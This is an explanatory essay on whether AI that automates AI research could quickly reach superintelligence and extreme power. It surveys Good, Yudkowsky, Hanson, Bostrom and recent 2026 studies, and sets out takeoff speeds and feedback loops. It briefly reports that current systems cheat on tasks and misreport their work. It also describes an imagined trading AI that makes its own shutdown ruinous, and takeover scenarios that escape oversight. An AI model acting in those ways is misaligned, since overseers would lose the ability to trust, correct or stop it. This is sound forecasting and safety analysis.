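# Would a rapid rise in machine intelligence soon produce extremely powerful systems?

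## The question and the steps of the argument

Since the 1960s, mathematicians, philosophers and AI researchers have discussed what would happen if machines became as intelligent as people. One well-known answer is that machine intelligence would quickly rise far past the human level, and that systems that intelligent would soon hold enormous power. Intelligence here means the ability to solve problems and learn across many kinds of task. Power means the ability to bring about large effects in the world, including against opposition. The claims about intelligence and power need different evidence, because someone can be very intelligent and still have little power, as a brilliant prisoner does.

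The answer mostly affects how much warning people would have and how much control they would keep. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that a very rapid rise would leave less time to steer away from dangerous capabilities or adapt to them. The group includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, and senior people at the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They give the example that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and administer every dose of vaccine. In one scenario from their paper, which Olson (2026) reported for the news site Axios in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, a year of advances arrives in weeks. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues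 that governments and other institutions rely on long deliberation and slow trial and error, which take far more time than that.

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) adds that larger jumps from one AI model to the next would take away society's chance to learn from the harm done by moderately capable systems. A rival a few months behind would also be much further behind in capability, making it more likely that one party wins outright. Speed also affects control. Chan and colleagues argue that as AI takes over AI research, people could lose both the opportunities to find faults and the expertise to fix them.

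### The five steps

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. AI reaches roughly human ability.
2. It goes on far beyond the human range, the span from a poor human performer to the best who has ever lived. The result is superintelligence: AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost all fields of thought.
3. The passage from human-level AI to superintelligence, which writers on the subject call takeoff, takes only a short time.
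4. Systems that intelligent gain extreme power.
5. They gain it soon after they become that intelligent.

The claims about intelligence are based mainly on two ideas. The first, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that animals, people and machines sit on a single scale of intelligence, where all of humanity takes up a small stretch that a machine growing more intelligent would cross quickly. The second is that AI able to do AI research would help build its successor, which would then do the research better. The claims about power are based on the idea that technology comes from intelligence, so more intelligence should bring more technology and whatever that technology makes possible.

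The claim that AI will rise rapidly to superintelligence is separate from the claim that a superintelligent system would be extremely powerful, and a person can accept either while rejecting the other. If the rise took sixty years and produced a system that could outmanoeuvre every government on Earth, only the second claim would be true. If it took a week, but the system's excellent theories and designs had to wait for laboratories, factories and permits, the rise would be rapid and the world would still barely change for years. Chan and colleagues take a rapid rise very seriously, but they write that even AI that is superhuman across the board might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

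Power could also come without superintelligence. In the comments under *Superintelligence 6*, an instalment of an online reading group on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, one reader imagined a stock-trading AI that arranges its investments so that switching it off would ruin many powerful institutions. Such a system would need to be very good at only one thing, as long as it chose one that brings power.

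Both claims affect how soon extremely powerful AI would arrive. If AI becomes extremely powerful only after it reaches superintelligence, the time between human-level AI and extremely powerful AI is the length of takeoff plus the time it takes to turn intelligence into power. If either part is long, extremely powerful AI will not arrive soon after human-level AI.

### Where the argument came from

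Nearly everyone in this debate goes back to a passage by the statistician I. J. Good. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He also wrote that human survival depends on building the machine early.

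Good's passage gives no timescale beyond what the word "explosion" implies, and it touches on power only in its condition that the machine be docile. It also starts from a machine that already surpasses the best humans, so it gives no reason to think that AI of ordinary human ability would quickly reach that level.

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about timescales in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013). Yudkowsky thought it likely that a single AI would at some point go "FOOM", meaning that within weeks or hours it would become far smarter than anything else around and able to deliver technology that would take humans decades. This definition does not separate intelligence from power. Hanson, who expected gradual growth shared across many projects, restated the claim as the view that in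 roughly a week a single AI would go from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world. He guessed that this meant growth by a factor of more than 10²⁰.

Yudkowsky replied that twenty orders of magnitude in a week did not sound right. He pictured some years of work to bring the AI to a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude before it had advanced nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules), then further growth. Later in the same discussion, Hanson explained that he was measuring growth in "total capacity to do things", something close to economic product. He reasoned that the world holds about ten orders of magnitude of humans, so a machine that can take it over must be about that much bigger than one human, and it presumably starts out smaller than one. They seem to have disagreed partly about what to measure. Hanson's number measures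 power, and a mind could become vastly more intelligent without becoming much more powerful.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the question of speed its most familiar form. As *Superintelligence 6* lays out the relevant chapter, Bostrom distinguished a fast takeoff of minutes to days, a moderate takeoff of months or years, and a slow takeoff of decades or centuries. He then offered a formula:

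*rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance*

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve with a given amount of effort. The rate at which intelligence rises is the first divided by the second, so doubling the effort doubles the rate if the difficulty stays the same, and leaves it unchanged if the difficulty doubles too. This formula is true by definition, so the argument depends on how the two quantities change. Bostrom expected effort to grow, at first because human-level AI would attract interest and money, and later because the system would pass "crossover", the point after which it does most of the work of improving itself. He expected the difficulty to fall, since a project could buy more hardware, and an AI that could read might take in the whole internet very fast. He thought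 a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, but did not rule out a slow one.

The host of the reading group did not think the argument held. One worry was about crossover, as an example with Google illustrates. Suppose Google makes its search 10% faster, and its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches. The company saves 0.05% of its work time, so its next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast as the last. This is a feedback loop, but it would take a very long time to notice. Another objection, from the comments, is that cheap hardware and ready-made text are one-off gains that developers would probably have used up before reaching human level. That was a good guess about text, at least, since developers trained their models on the internet long before those models could match human experts at research.

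### Who accepts which part

Some people doubt what would follow a rise in machine intelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly thinks that faster thought would not speed up progress much, because slower processes would soon limit it. By contrast, *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on an online forum, defines takeoff as a process that ends when an AI is superintelligent and "capable enough to control the fate of civilization". The page allows for a "soft" takeoff that lasts years or decades, so under its definition even a slow rise ends in enormous power.

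| View | A rapid rise to superintelligence? | Extreme power as a result? | Soon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Yes, possibly for one system | Yes |
| Bostrom | Likely, though a slow rise is possible | Yes, it could take over the world | Likely |
| Soft takeoff, in *AI Takeoff* | No | Yes | Only after a long rise |
| Hanson | Not in one project that outruns the rest | For machines as a whole, over time | No sudden takeover |
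| Kelly | Not his main target | Limited by slower processes | No |
| Chan and colleagues | Possible, on preliminary evidence | It could badly weaken existing checks on power | Uncertain |

The table simplifies people's views. Hanson agrees that machines will eventually hold much of the world's knowledge and intelligence, and he told a 2011 audience that somebody ought to be working on the possibility that Yudkowsky was right. He disagreed with Yudkowsky about how likely that was.

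### How short is a short time?

Writers who predict a short takeoff can mean very different lengths of time. Yudkowsky's "weeks" fall between Bostrom's fast and moderate takeoffs. *Foom & Doom 1*, a later essay, describes the typical scenario as taking days, weeks, or maybe months, with a small team and very little computing hardware. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky's process could take a few hours or a few years, depending on when one starts counting, but not decades. A ten-year takeoff would be moderate in Bostrom's scheme and soft in the forum's.

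Yudkowsky did not care much about the exact figure because everything people experience as quick or slow fits into a narrow band of computing steps. A processor running at two billion cycles per second performs about 10¹⁵ sequential steps in a week, 10¹⁷ in two years and 10¹⁹ in a century. In *hard takeoff*, a post from the 2008 debate, he argued that an AI improving itself should either peter out or accelerate rapidly, because staying at a pace comfortable for humans would require an improbably exact law of diminishing returns. One reader objected that it was odd to rule out six months when Yudkowsky had, in the same post, given up on predicting the trajectory with mathematics. Yudkowsky replied that one can estimate the size of a target without knowing exactly where the projectile will go. His point is fair, but it depends on the possible speeds being spread widely over the whole scale,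 and the same reader pointed out that humans would do all the early work, at human speed.

Yudkowsky wrote that the argument does not need the rise to take only a week, and would still hold if it took two years. Hanson replied that if people could see the AI after the first year, they would have a year left to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years may be difficult but is not unheard of. So the amount of warning depends on when people notice the AI as well as on how long the rise takes.

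A *sudden* takeoff takes less than a month, a *fast* one takes between a month and two years, and a *slow* one takes longer, with a decade as the usual example. Power comes *soon* if it follows superintelligence within about two years. These cutoffs are somewhat arbitrary, but they let a reader tell when two people are contradicting each other.

Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean that AI speeds up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. The pace of progress does not by itself determine the length of takeoff, which is the time it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. A year of progress at ten times today's pace delivers ten years' worth of advances, but whether that is enough to reach superintelligence depends on how far it is from human-level AI.

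### How developers build AI, and where it stands

A current AI model is a very large collection of numbers that a computer uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. During *training*, the developer gives the model enormous amounts of data and practice problems and repeatedly adjusts the numbers to improve the output. A long training run can take three months or more. *Running* the model means using it after training. Training and running both use *compute*, which means computing hardware and the processing it does.

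The ability to run models matters to this argument because a developer can run many copies of a model at once. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI matched experts at AI research and cost about as much to run as today's systems, a single leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that leading developers employ.

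*Algorithmic progress* means getting more capability from the same compute through better algorithms, data and methods. It can feed back into research far more quickly than better hardware can, because a developer can use an improved model to help develop the next one almost immediately, while new chips and data centres usually take years to manufacture and build.

As of December 2026, AI has reached human ability in some kinds of work but not others, and nobody has publicly shown a superintelligence. Chan and colleagues report that the best systems complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from tasks of a few seconds in 2023. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work while people supervised it only in broad terms, and by August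 that share had reached 26%. Yet systems still cheat on tasks and misreport what they did, and OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that the company's experienced researchers can solve. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues judged that productivity gains had not reached the level that would set off an intelligence explosion, but were probably getting close. This unevenness in ability makes it hard to say when takeoff starts. A system can be better than experts at one part of a job and worse at the next, so "roughly human ability" may cover a period of years.

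## The argument from the scale of intelligence

If "roughly human ability" covers a wide stretch of the scale of intelligence, AI could spend years or decades crossing it. Yudkowsky's best-known argument is that this stretch is narrow. He made it with a drawing in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*.

Yudkowsky drew a scale of intelligence that puts a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein close together near the bottom and continues far above Einstein. He wrote that in everyday life the scale seems to run only from the village idiot to Einstein, because other humans are the only minds people deal with socially. He placed the two close together because they have nearly the same brain. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and any genetic differences between them are small adjustments to one design. He added that a chimpanzee could not tell which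 of them was the genius. The difference in design between the village idiot and a chimpanzee is far greater.

Yudkowsky was arguing against an evenly spaced scale, which Carl Shulman, another writer on the future of AI, thought some academics were using. The scale places a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot, an average human, a college professor, a "transhuman" (a person enhanced by technology) and Einstein at equal intervals, so Einstein is as far above the average person as the average person is above a mouse. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held something like this view. When he saw Yudkowsky's drawing at a conference in 2006, he said that Einstein "should be way off on the right". Yudkowsky was speechless, because he thought the right-hand end was for things like planet-sized computers. He admitted that he got this picture from science fiction, which is not evidence.

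The essay gives no dates. Scott Alexander spelled out the forecast that people drew from it in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. If AI reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimp in 2030, then on the evenly spaced scale it might match an average person in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. On Yudkowsky's scale, it could match the average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

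There would also be little warning. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky wrote that AI looks stuck to people who measure it on the everyday scale, because it stays below the village idiot year after year. On a scale that starts with a rock and goes up through bacteria, spiders, lizards, mice and chimps, the same AI has been climbing steadily. Anyone who took notice only when it reached the bottom of the human range would have very little time left.

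### What the line measures

The drawing has no units, so it doesn't show whether Einstein is 20% smarter than the reader, or three or ten times as smart. In a 2008 discussion on the blog Overcoming Bias, one commenter remarked that everyone can agree on the order of the points without knowing the distances between them. Those distances could stand for at least three things.

One is *brain design*, or how differently two brains are built. Yudkowsky's reasons concern this measure, and it does put the village idiot and Einstein very close together. But another reader pointed out that mice also have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum. If having the same parts puts Einstein close to the village idiot, it also puts him close to the mouse.

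Another is *performance*, or what each mind can do. By this measure, the human range looks wide. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, mentions a session of the Putnam mathematics competition in which a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. It also cites a 1957 finding that the best researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. How wide the range looks depends heavily on which tasks count. As a commenter on Overcoming Bias noted, a scale based on theoretical physics puts the average person near the chimp and the mouse, one based on language puts the average person close to Einstein, and one based on vision puts Einstein, the average person and the chimp close together.

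The line could also measure *effort to build*, the work it takes to get a machine from one point to the next. A forecast about time needs this reading. At a given pace of research, getting an AI from the village idiot to Einstein could take thirty years, however similar the two brains are. Getting from the drawing to the forecast requires assuming that minds with similar designs take similar effort to build, which can easily be false. A program that differs from a working one by a single character may not run at all, and finding the error can take a week.

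Anna Salamon, a reader of Overcoming Bias, raised a version of this point with Yudkowsky at the time. She distinguished the effort needed to design a mind from what the mind can accomplish. She thought the chimp-to-human gap was obviously larger than the gap between humans on the scale of effort, because it took much longer to evolve, but less obviously larger on the scale of accomplishment. Yudkowsky agreed that these were different scales but doubted they would diverge as much as his critics thought. He said he was trying to discuss the "generator" of accomplishments, whatever it is in a mind that produces them. If one clone of Einstein spends his life in an asylum and another gets to do physics, their achievements will differ enormously even though the generator is the same.

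He also imagined a virus that kills enough clever people to lower the whole distribution of intelligence by one standard deviation. He argued that the next generation would still have physicists, some of whom would have managed a McDonald's in the old world. This is a good reason to distrust achievements as a measure of a person's underlying ability, but it isn't evidence of how much work an AI developer would need to do to raise a system from one person's level of ability to another's.

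### From apes to humans

Chimpanzees and humans both evolved, so evolutionary time gives at least a rough measure of the design work that separates them. Yudkowsky used this measure in 2013 to make a more careful case. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, with a larger prefrontal cortex and presumably many small adjustments, but the overall anatomy has hardly changed. Only a few hundred thousand generations separate the two species. Yet humans can do things, such as landing on the Moon, that chimpanzees could not begin to do. A fairly small amount of additional design work seems to have produced a vast gain in ability.

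He then asked whether the gains were getting harder to find. If each improvement had required ten times as much natural selection as the last, the step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans should have taken far longer than the step to *Homo erectus* from *Australopithecus*, an earlier, more ape-like ancestor. It took about 1.8 million years, compared with 3.2 million for the earlier step. One could object that these fossils are arbitrary markers, and that less may have changed in the later period. Yudkowsky replied that brain sizes, tools, campfires and throat shapes seem to show steady or slightly accelerating change, though he admitted that this part of his case was not fully rigorous.

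His argument from energy is stronger. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking with fewer cells. If more thinking no longer helped the animal survive and reproduce, its descendants should evolve smaller brains and save the energy. Our ancestors' brains grew, so more thinking must still have been worth the energy.

There is also some mathematics. In standard evolutionary theory, a single new mutation that raises its carrier's reproductive success by a fraction *s* has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading to the whole population, and it takes roughly

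*2 ln(N) / s*

generations to do so, where *N* is the size of the population. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 500,000, that is a 6% chance and 875 generations. A mutation with a hundredth of that advantage would need 87,500 generations and would nearly always die out first. If improvements to the brain had dwindled to almost nothing, then, brain evolution would have more or less stopped. The formula is about reproductive success, however, which is different from intelligence. Yudkowsky accepted that if our ancestors strongly preferred clever mates, tiny improvements in thinking could have brought outsized reproductive rewards, and the record would then make intelligence look easier to improve than it was.

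Selection on brains may also have been much stronger in the human line than before, in which case the short time understates how much selection took place. Yudkowsky thought this was quite likely, but that it could not have changed the design too much, because a mutation that is useful only alongside another cannot spread by selection until the other is common, and complex new machinery needs a long series of such steps.

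Yudkowsky argued that engineers should find each step easier than evolution did because, unlike evolution, they can plan ahead. He said he would be astonished if it took 80 years to build an AI equivalent to *Homo erectus* and then another 90 to reach the level of modern humans. Evolution needed hundreds of millions of years for the first part and under two million for the second. He compared human intelligence to the icing on a chimpanzee cake, meaning that it would be strange if engineers could build chimpanzee-level intelligence and then got stuck on the much smaller step to human intelligence.

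The argument is persuasive if engineers follow something like evolution's route. Yudkowsky allowed that an AI might match *Homo erectus* on most tasks without being built anything like one, and that predictions about the icing would then no longer hold. Developers have taken a different route from evolution's, training their models on an enormous amount of human writing without first building a working artificial chimpanzee.

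#### Did culture make the difference?

One reply is that most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees comes from knowledge accumulated over generations. No human brain could get to the Moon on its own. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, where a "sharp left turn" means a sudden jump in what AI can do, Quintin Pope (2023) calculates that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution, even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns survives in the culture. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* summarises him as saying that this gain fully explains the jump in human abilities.

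Pope argues that AI training offers no gain like the one humans made when they began passing on what they learned. An animal's brain takes billions of learning steps during its life, but almost everything it learned is lost when it dies, and evolution then takes only one small step. Once humans could save even a little of that learning, they were bound to advance much faster. AI developers do not delete each trained model and start again with a slightly adjusted design, so they have no comparable loss to recover.

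Yudkowsky had already considered an earlier form of this reply. He pointed out that culture needs brains that can use it. If someone could transfer skills directly from one chimpanzee to another, chimpanzees would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. Many animals also learn from their parents, but none of them has built a civilisation, so the ability to pass on what they learn cannot be enough.

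His other answer was that humans may have only just begun to share knowledge well. People cannot copy a complete skill to someone else, whereas AIs might, and thousands of copies of an artificial Einstein could share everything they learned. But the first small improvement in sharing could have brought most of the benefit. In Yudkowsky's example, a thousand people who share 1% of their knowledge outdo a hundred million who share none, but it doesn't follow that a thousand who share everything would outdo a hundred million who share 1%. On the other hand, the printing press came long after speech and writing and still seems to have brought enormous benefits.

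The cultural reply considerably weakens the original argument. A small change in the brain did lead to a vast change in ability, but much of that change came through culture, and becoming capable of culture was a one-time step. The human case is therefore poor evidence that another small improvement to an individual mind would produce a similar leap. AIs might still make such a leap by pooling what they learn, but that claim would need its own evidence.

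#### Was evolution even trying?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has a different reply, which Richard Ngo quotes and examines in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Christiano argues that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science, technology or the ability to build up a culture, so simple changes that would have made them much better at these things could go unused for millions of years. When conditions changed and these abilities became advantageous, they improved very quickly. AI developers are always trying to make useful systems, so they should pick up simple improvements as they go, and usefulness should rise more smoothly.

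Ngo tests this by asking why no other animal has an advanced culture. He gives a 45% chance that the main reason is the one Christiano gives, that evolution was not directly selecting for cultural skills. He gives 40% to the explanation that those skills are not much use until an animal is already clever and sociable, and 15% to the explanation that they are too complex for less capable animals to acquire. He calls these estimates very rough.

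The 40% possibility would mean that abrupt jumps are inherent in the problem. If animals copy a skill correctly 90% of the time, the skill passes through about ten attempts on average before one fails. At 95%, it passes through about twenty. This modest improvement in copying doubles how long a skill lasts, so culture could suddenly become worthwhile as general ability rises. Something similar could happen to an AI even if its developers were watching for usefulness the whole time.

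Developers can also miss improvements. Ngo gives only a 30% chance that they will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their systems, and recalls that the field dismissed neural networks for years after an influential critique. A reader objected that this misses Christiano's point that developers, unlike evolution, are at least looking for useful improvements, even if they are no cleverer at finding them. Ngo's best answer is that developers often cannot train directly for what they want. They train on tasks they can measure and hope the skills carry over, so they could still miss improvements as evolution did. Even so, he says he moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff.

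### Why such similar brains differ so much

The evolutionary argument is about the gap between species. No line of ancestors evolved from the village idiot to Einstein, so we cannot use evolutionary time to estimate how much work that step takes. The only remaining evidence is the similarity of human brains, and AI Impacts argues that we can learn very little from it.

New harmful mutations arise in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so a population always carries some. If some of these mutations affect the brain, people will differ in intelligence whether brains are easy or hard to improve. Breaking a random part of a machine often makes it worse, but this does not mean that the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. As an extreme case, a brain-dead person's brain has much the same architecture as a living person's, but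 nobody would conclude from this that an AI as capable as the first is nearly as capable as the second.

The argument is not evidence for a slow passage from the village idiot's level to Einstein's either. If the village idiot is roughly Einstein with some broken parts, an engineer who copied the human design without the faults might start at Einstein's level and never build the village idiot. An engineer who took another route would have no such shortcut. AI Impacts gives an example of evidence that would help. If people were rapidly becoming more intelligent because of new improvements to the brain's architecture, that would suggest such improvements are not very hard to find.

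Alexander had found Yudkowsky's drawing very convincing until he saw Grace's examples of game-playing programs that took decades to progress from the level of a poor human player to that of the best. Yudkowsky has since conceded that he underestimated that distance. Alexander did not think that harmful mutations explained everything, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still seemed immeasurably larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein. He tried out other explanations on Slate Star Codex.

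Perhaps people are bad at chess because brains did not evolve for it. Alexander imagines a child whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it runs only *Minecraft*. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of *Minecraft* blocks, and it is very slow. A weak chess player might be using a brain in the same roundabout way, while a master has found a way to use much more of its power. The range of human chess ability would then be huge even though human brains are alike. If this fully explained the range, AI should pass quickly through the human range in tasks that brains did evolve for, such as seeing and moving. But in 2017 Alexander's impression was that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

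Or perhaps AI is rarely at a human level in any real sense. A self-driving car had far better reflexes than a person but handled ice and animals on the road much worse, so its average ability fell within the range of human drivers. Alexander found it suspicious that the average should fall in the human range so often. A commenter sensibly answered that people only compare humans with computers on tasks where both have a chance, which excludes tasks like spreadsheet calculations.

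The last possibility is that Hofstadter was right and the human range is enormous. Alexander imagines a "zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If a project took five years to reach chimp level and kept gaining four points a year, it would need another 45 years to reach Einstein's level. Brain size gives this view a little support. In one sample of 46 men, brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres, a spread of 450, and the smallest was only 550 larger than the largest chimpanzee brains. But size is a weak guide to intelligence. Yudkowsky puts its correlation with measured IQ at about 0.3, and notes that the mathematician John von Neumann did not seem to need a brain even twice the usual size.

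If the human range is wide, AI would take longer to get through it, but might then go a very long way past it. If evolution got from 20 to 200 in a few million years, intelligence must be quite easy to scale up once the basic design is there. Alexander compares it to the hydrogen bomb, which was very hard to invent but can be made much bigger by adding more hydrogen.

### Is there a single line at all?

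All of these distances make sense only if every kind of mind can be placed on a single line. The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel deny that this is possible in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment. There are many possible goals and environments, and no principled way to weight them. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another equally reasonable formula might give it a very different score. This matters for any claim that intelligence will grow exponentially, because exponential growth has to be growth in some quantity.

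People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so a single number can fairly summarize a person's intelligence, but this correlation need not hold for machines. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that language models can score above the human average on IQ tests, which clearly does not establish that they have human-level intelligence in general. They call AI "strange intelligence" because it combines abilities in patterns that people do not expect. For example, an image-recognition system that is almost always right may misidentify a picture after changes too slight for a person to see. They think this mixture is much more likely to continue than to give way to a system that outdoes people at virtually every intellectual task.

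In *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares agree that intelligence is not one simple quantity, that more computing hardware may not always make an AI smarter, and that progress can run into bottlenecks. But they see no reason why progress should stop close to the human level. Animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, yet there is a clear gap between humans and chimpanzees. A similar gap could open up between AI and humans.

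This is a good answer to the objection that superintelligence makes no sense without a single scale. If a system beats the best humans in almost every field, it ranks above them under almost any weighting of the fields. It is a weaker defence of the claim that AI would pass quickly through the human range, because without a single scale each field has its own range, which AI may cross at a different time. Suppose AI passes the best managers fifteen years after it passes the best mathematicians. Even if it crossed the human range in each field in a month, superintelligence, which requires almost all fields, would still come many years after the first crossing.

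### Room above the human level

A rapid rise in machine intelligence would also produce extremely powerful systems only if intelligence can go far beyond the human level. Yudkowsky thinks that humans are nowhere near the limit, because evolution did not shape their brains for scientific work. In the Read the Sequences essay, he says that humans evolved to hunt deer and then argue about who deserves more of the meat, and that doing physics with such a brain is a bit like building the fastest car ever made out of Jello. A person has trillions of connections between brain cells and still struggles to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper.

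Brains and computers also differ physically. A brain cell can fire only about a hundred times a second, so a one-second thought can have at most about a hundred steps that depend on one another. Yudkowsky estimates that an ordinary 2013 processor could run about 10¹⁴ steps one after another in a day. A program can also move to a larger computer or pass an exact copy of a skill to another program, and an AI might rewrite the code it thinks with. Humans can do none of these things. Chess is an example of a skill with room for improvement beyond the best human. By 2013, the program Deep Rybka 3 was far stronger than the former world champion Garry Kasparov while performing only 2.8 billion operations per second.

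Some people suspect that there is nothing important above human intelligence because humans can already understand anything that can be understood. The idea comes from computer science, where one sufficiently general machine can imitate any other, given enough time and memory. Yudkowsky replies that a person who cannot grasp linear algebra could in principle spend an eternity simulating von Neumann's brain with a pencil and an endless strip of paper, and would still not understand linear algebra. He finds it striking that every future technology people can imagine seems to be within human understanding, but this is weak evidence because people would have trouble imagining a technology they could not understand.

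The more serious doubt is that intelligence far above the human level may be possible but take too much computation to reach. On many problems in computer science, each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computation, and the same may be true of intelligence. Yudkowsky answers that evolution got from *Australopithecus* to humans without a hundredfold increase in brain size, and that he knows of no reason why the difficulty should rise sharply just past the human level. But he also notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and that difficult births do not seem to be a hard limit on head size. Selection for bigger brains apparently stopped fairly recently. Fossils can't show whether this happened because more intelligence no longer led to many more children, in which case an AI developer has nothing to worry about, or because more brain tissue no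 longer added much intelligence.

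## The argument from AI that improves AI

The main argument for a rapid rise is now that AI could supply an enormous research staff, and a larger staff should raise intelligence above the human level sooner, however hard that is. This argument doesn't depend on there being a single scale of intelligence, or on how far the village idiot is from Einstein. It requires only that AI be good at the research and development that produces better AI.

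Chan and colleagues describe the argument as a loop. AI systems take over more and more research tasks and do them faster and better than people can, which is like hiring more, smarter and faster researchers. This workforce builds better AI systems, which enlarge the workforce again. In Good's 1965 version, one machine designs a better machine, whereas in the modern version a company runs a very large number of copies of one model, all working on its successor, and the loop can start before AI surpasses the best humans at everything.

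To show why the size of the workforce matters, they imagine that today's AI researchers were ten times fewer or ten times slower. Progress would probably slow dramatically, so a larger workforce would plausibly speed it up, though it's less clear by how much. In a restaurant, for example, losing nine-tenths of the cooks would make dinner very late, but having ten times as many wouldn't get it served ten times as fast.

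Many technologies help to improve themselves. Better computer chips run better chip-design software. Chan and colleagues think AI may be different because of the share of the research it could do. A tool that does 5% of the research can't speed up the whole process much, however good it becomes, just as a faster search engine would barely speed up the work of Google's engineers. If AI does all of the research, every improvement to AI speeds up the whole process.

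At that point, even today's pace of improvement would quickly increase the number of automated researchers. The price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task. Some of that drop came from better hardware. If software improvements alone could sustain the same rates, a developer could run a hundred times as many automated researchers on the same machines after eight months to just over two years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

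Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bolder version of this case in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AI research involves no physical work. A researcher reads papers, thinks of a question, writes the code for an experiment, interprets the result and starts again, all at a computer. The common doubt that AI will transform the world soon because it is bad at physical work, such as running a biology laboratory, therefore doesn't apply to AI research. Some of the field's biggest advances were also very simple, such as adding the input of a step in a neural network to its output.

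He expected the equivalent of about 100 million automated researchers, who could make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. A company could train one and then copy it, whereas it has to train each new human employee separately. He pointed out that this rate of progress would be a tenfold speed-up from roughly a million times as much research effort, so his forecast already allows for enormous waste.

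### Why software could improve fastest

AI developers can make progress with better software or with more and better hardware. Software here means everything except the hardware, including the ordinary code that lets a model use tools. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops, one for software and two for hardware. It also estimates how likely each loop is to keep accelerating once AI does all the work, setting aside regulation and conflict.

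| Loop | What AI improves | Main delay | Chance that it keeps accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | About 3 months to train a new leading model | About 50% |
| Chip technology | The quality of chips | Many months to make a large stock of new chips | About 65% alone, 75% with software |
| Chip production | The number of chips, with robots that build and run the factories | Years to build a factory | About 80% alone, 90% with the other two |

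Some software improvements don't need a long training run, but better chips take longer to make a difference. A factory can start making a new design within weeks, but a few new chips won't help much when a company already has a vast number of old ones. Sales of AI chips by Nvidia, the largest maker, had been doubling about every twelve months, so Davidson and colleagues estimate it would take about a year to make as many new chips as already existed.

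Developers will probably automate software research before work on chips, because they own the data they need and know how their staff work. Much of the knowledge of how to make chips is passed from master to apprentice at other companies, and testing a new chip requires physical experiments. Automating chip production would also require very good robots, and progress in robotics has been slow.

Davidson and colleagues think the software loop, which is the fastest, is also the least likely to keep accelerating. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, as long as they have the materials, but software progress could slow even if the number of researchers doubles, because new ideas may become more than twice as hard to find. If the software loop stops accelerating, the hardware loops could still cause an intelligence explosion, but it could hardly finish within months because it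 would have to wait for new factories.

They also estimate how far each loop could go before it reached physical limits. They measure this in effective compute, the compute that would be needed to get the same result without the better software. Software could raise it by about 13 orders of magnitude, chip technology by another 6, and chip production by another 5, or by 14 if people captured all of the sun's energy. In recent years, an increase of three orders of magnitude has brought a jump in ability about as large as that from OpenAI's GPT-3 to GPT-4. If that continued, software alone could produce about four more such jumps.

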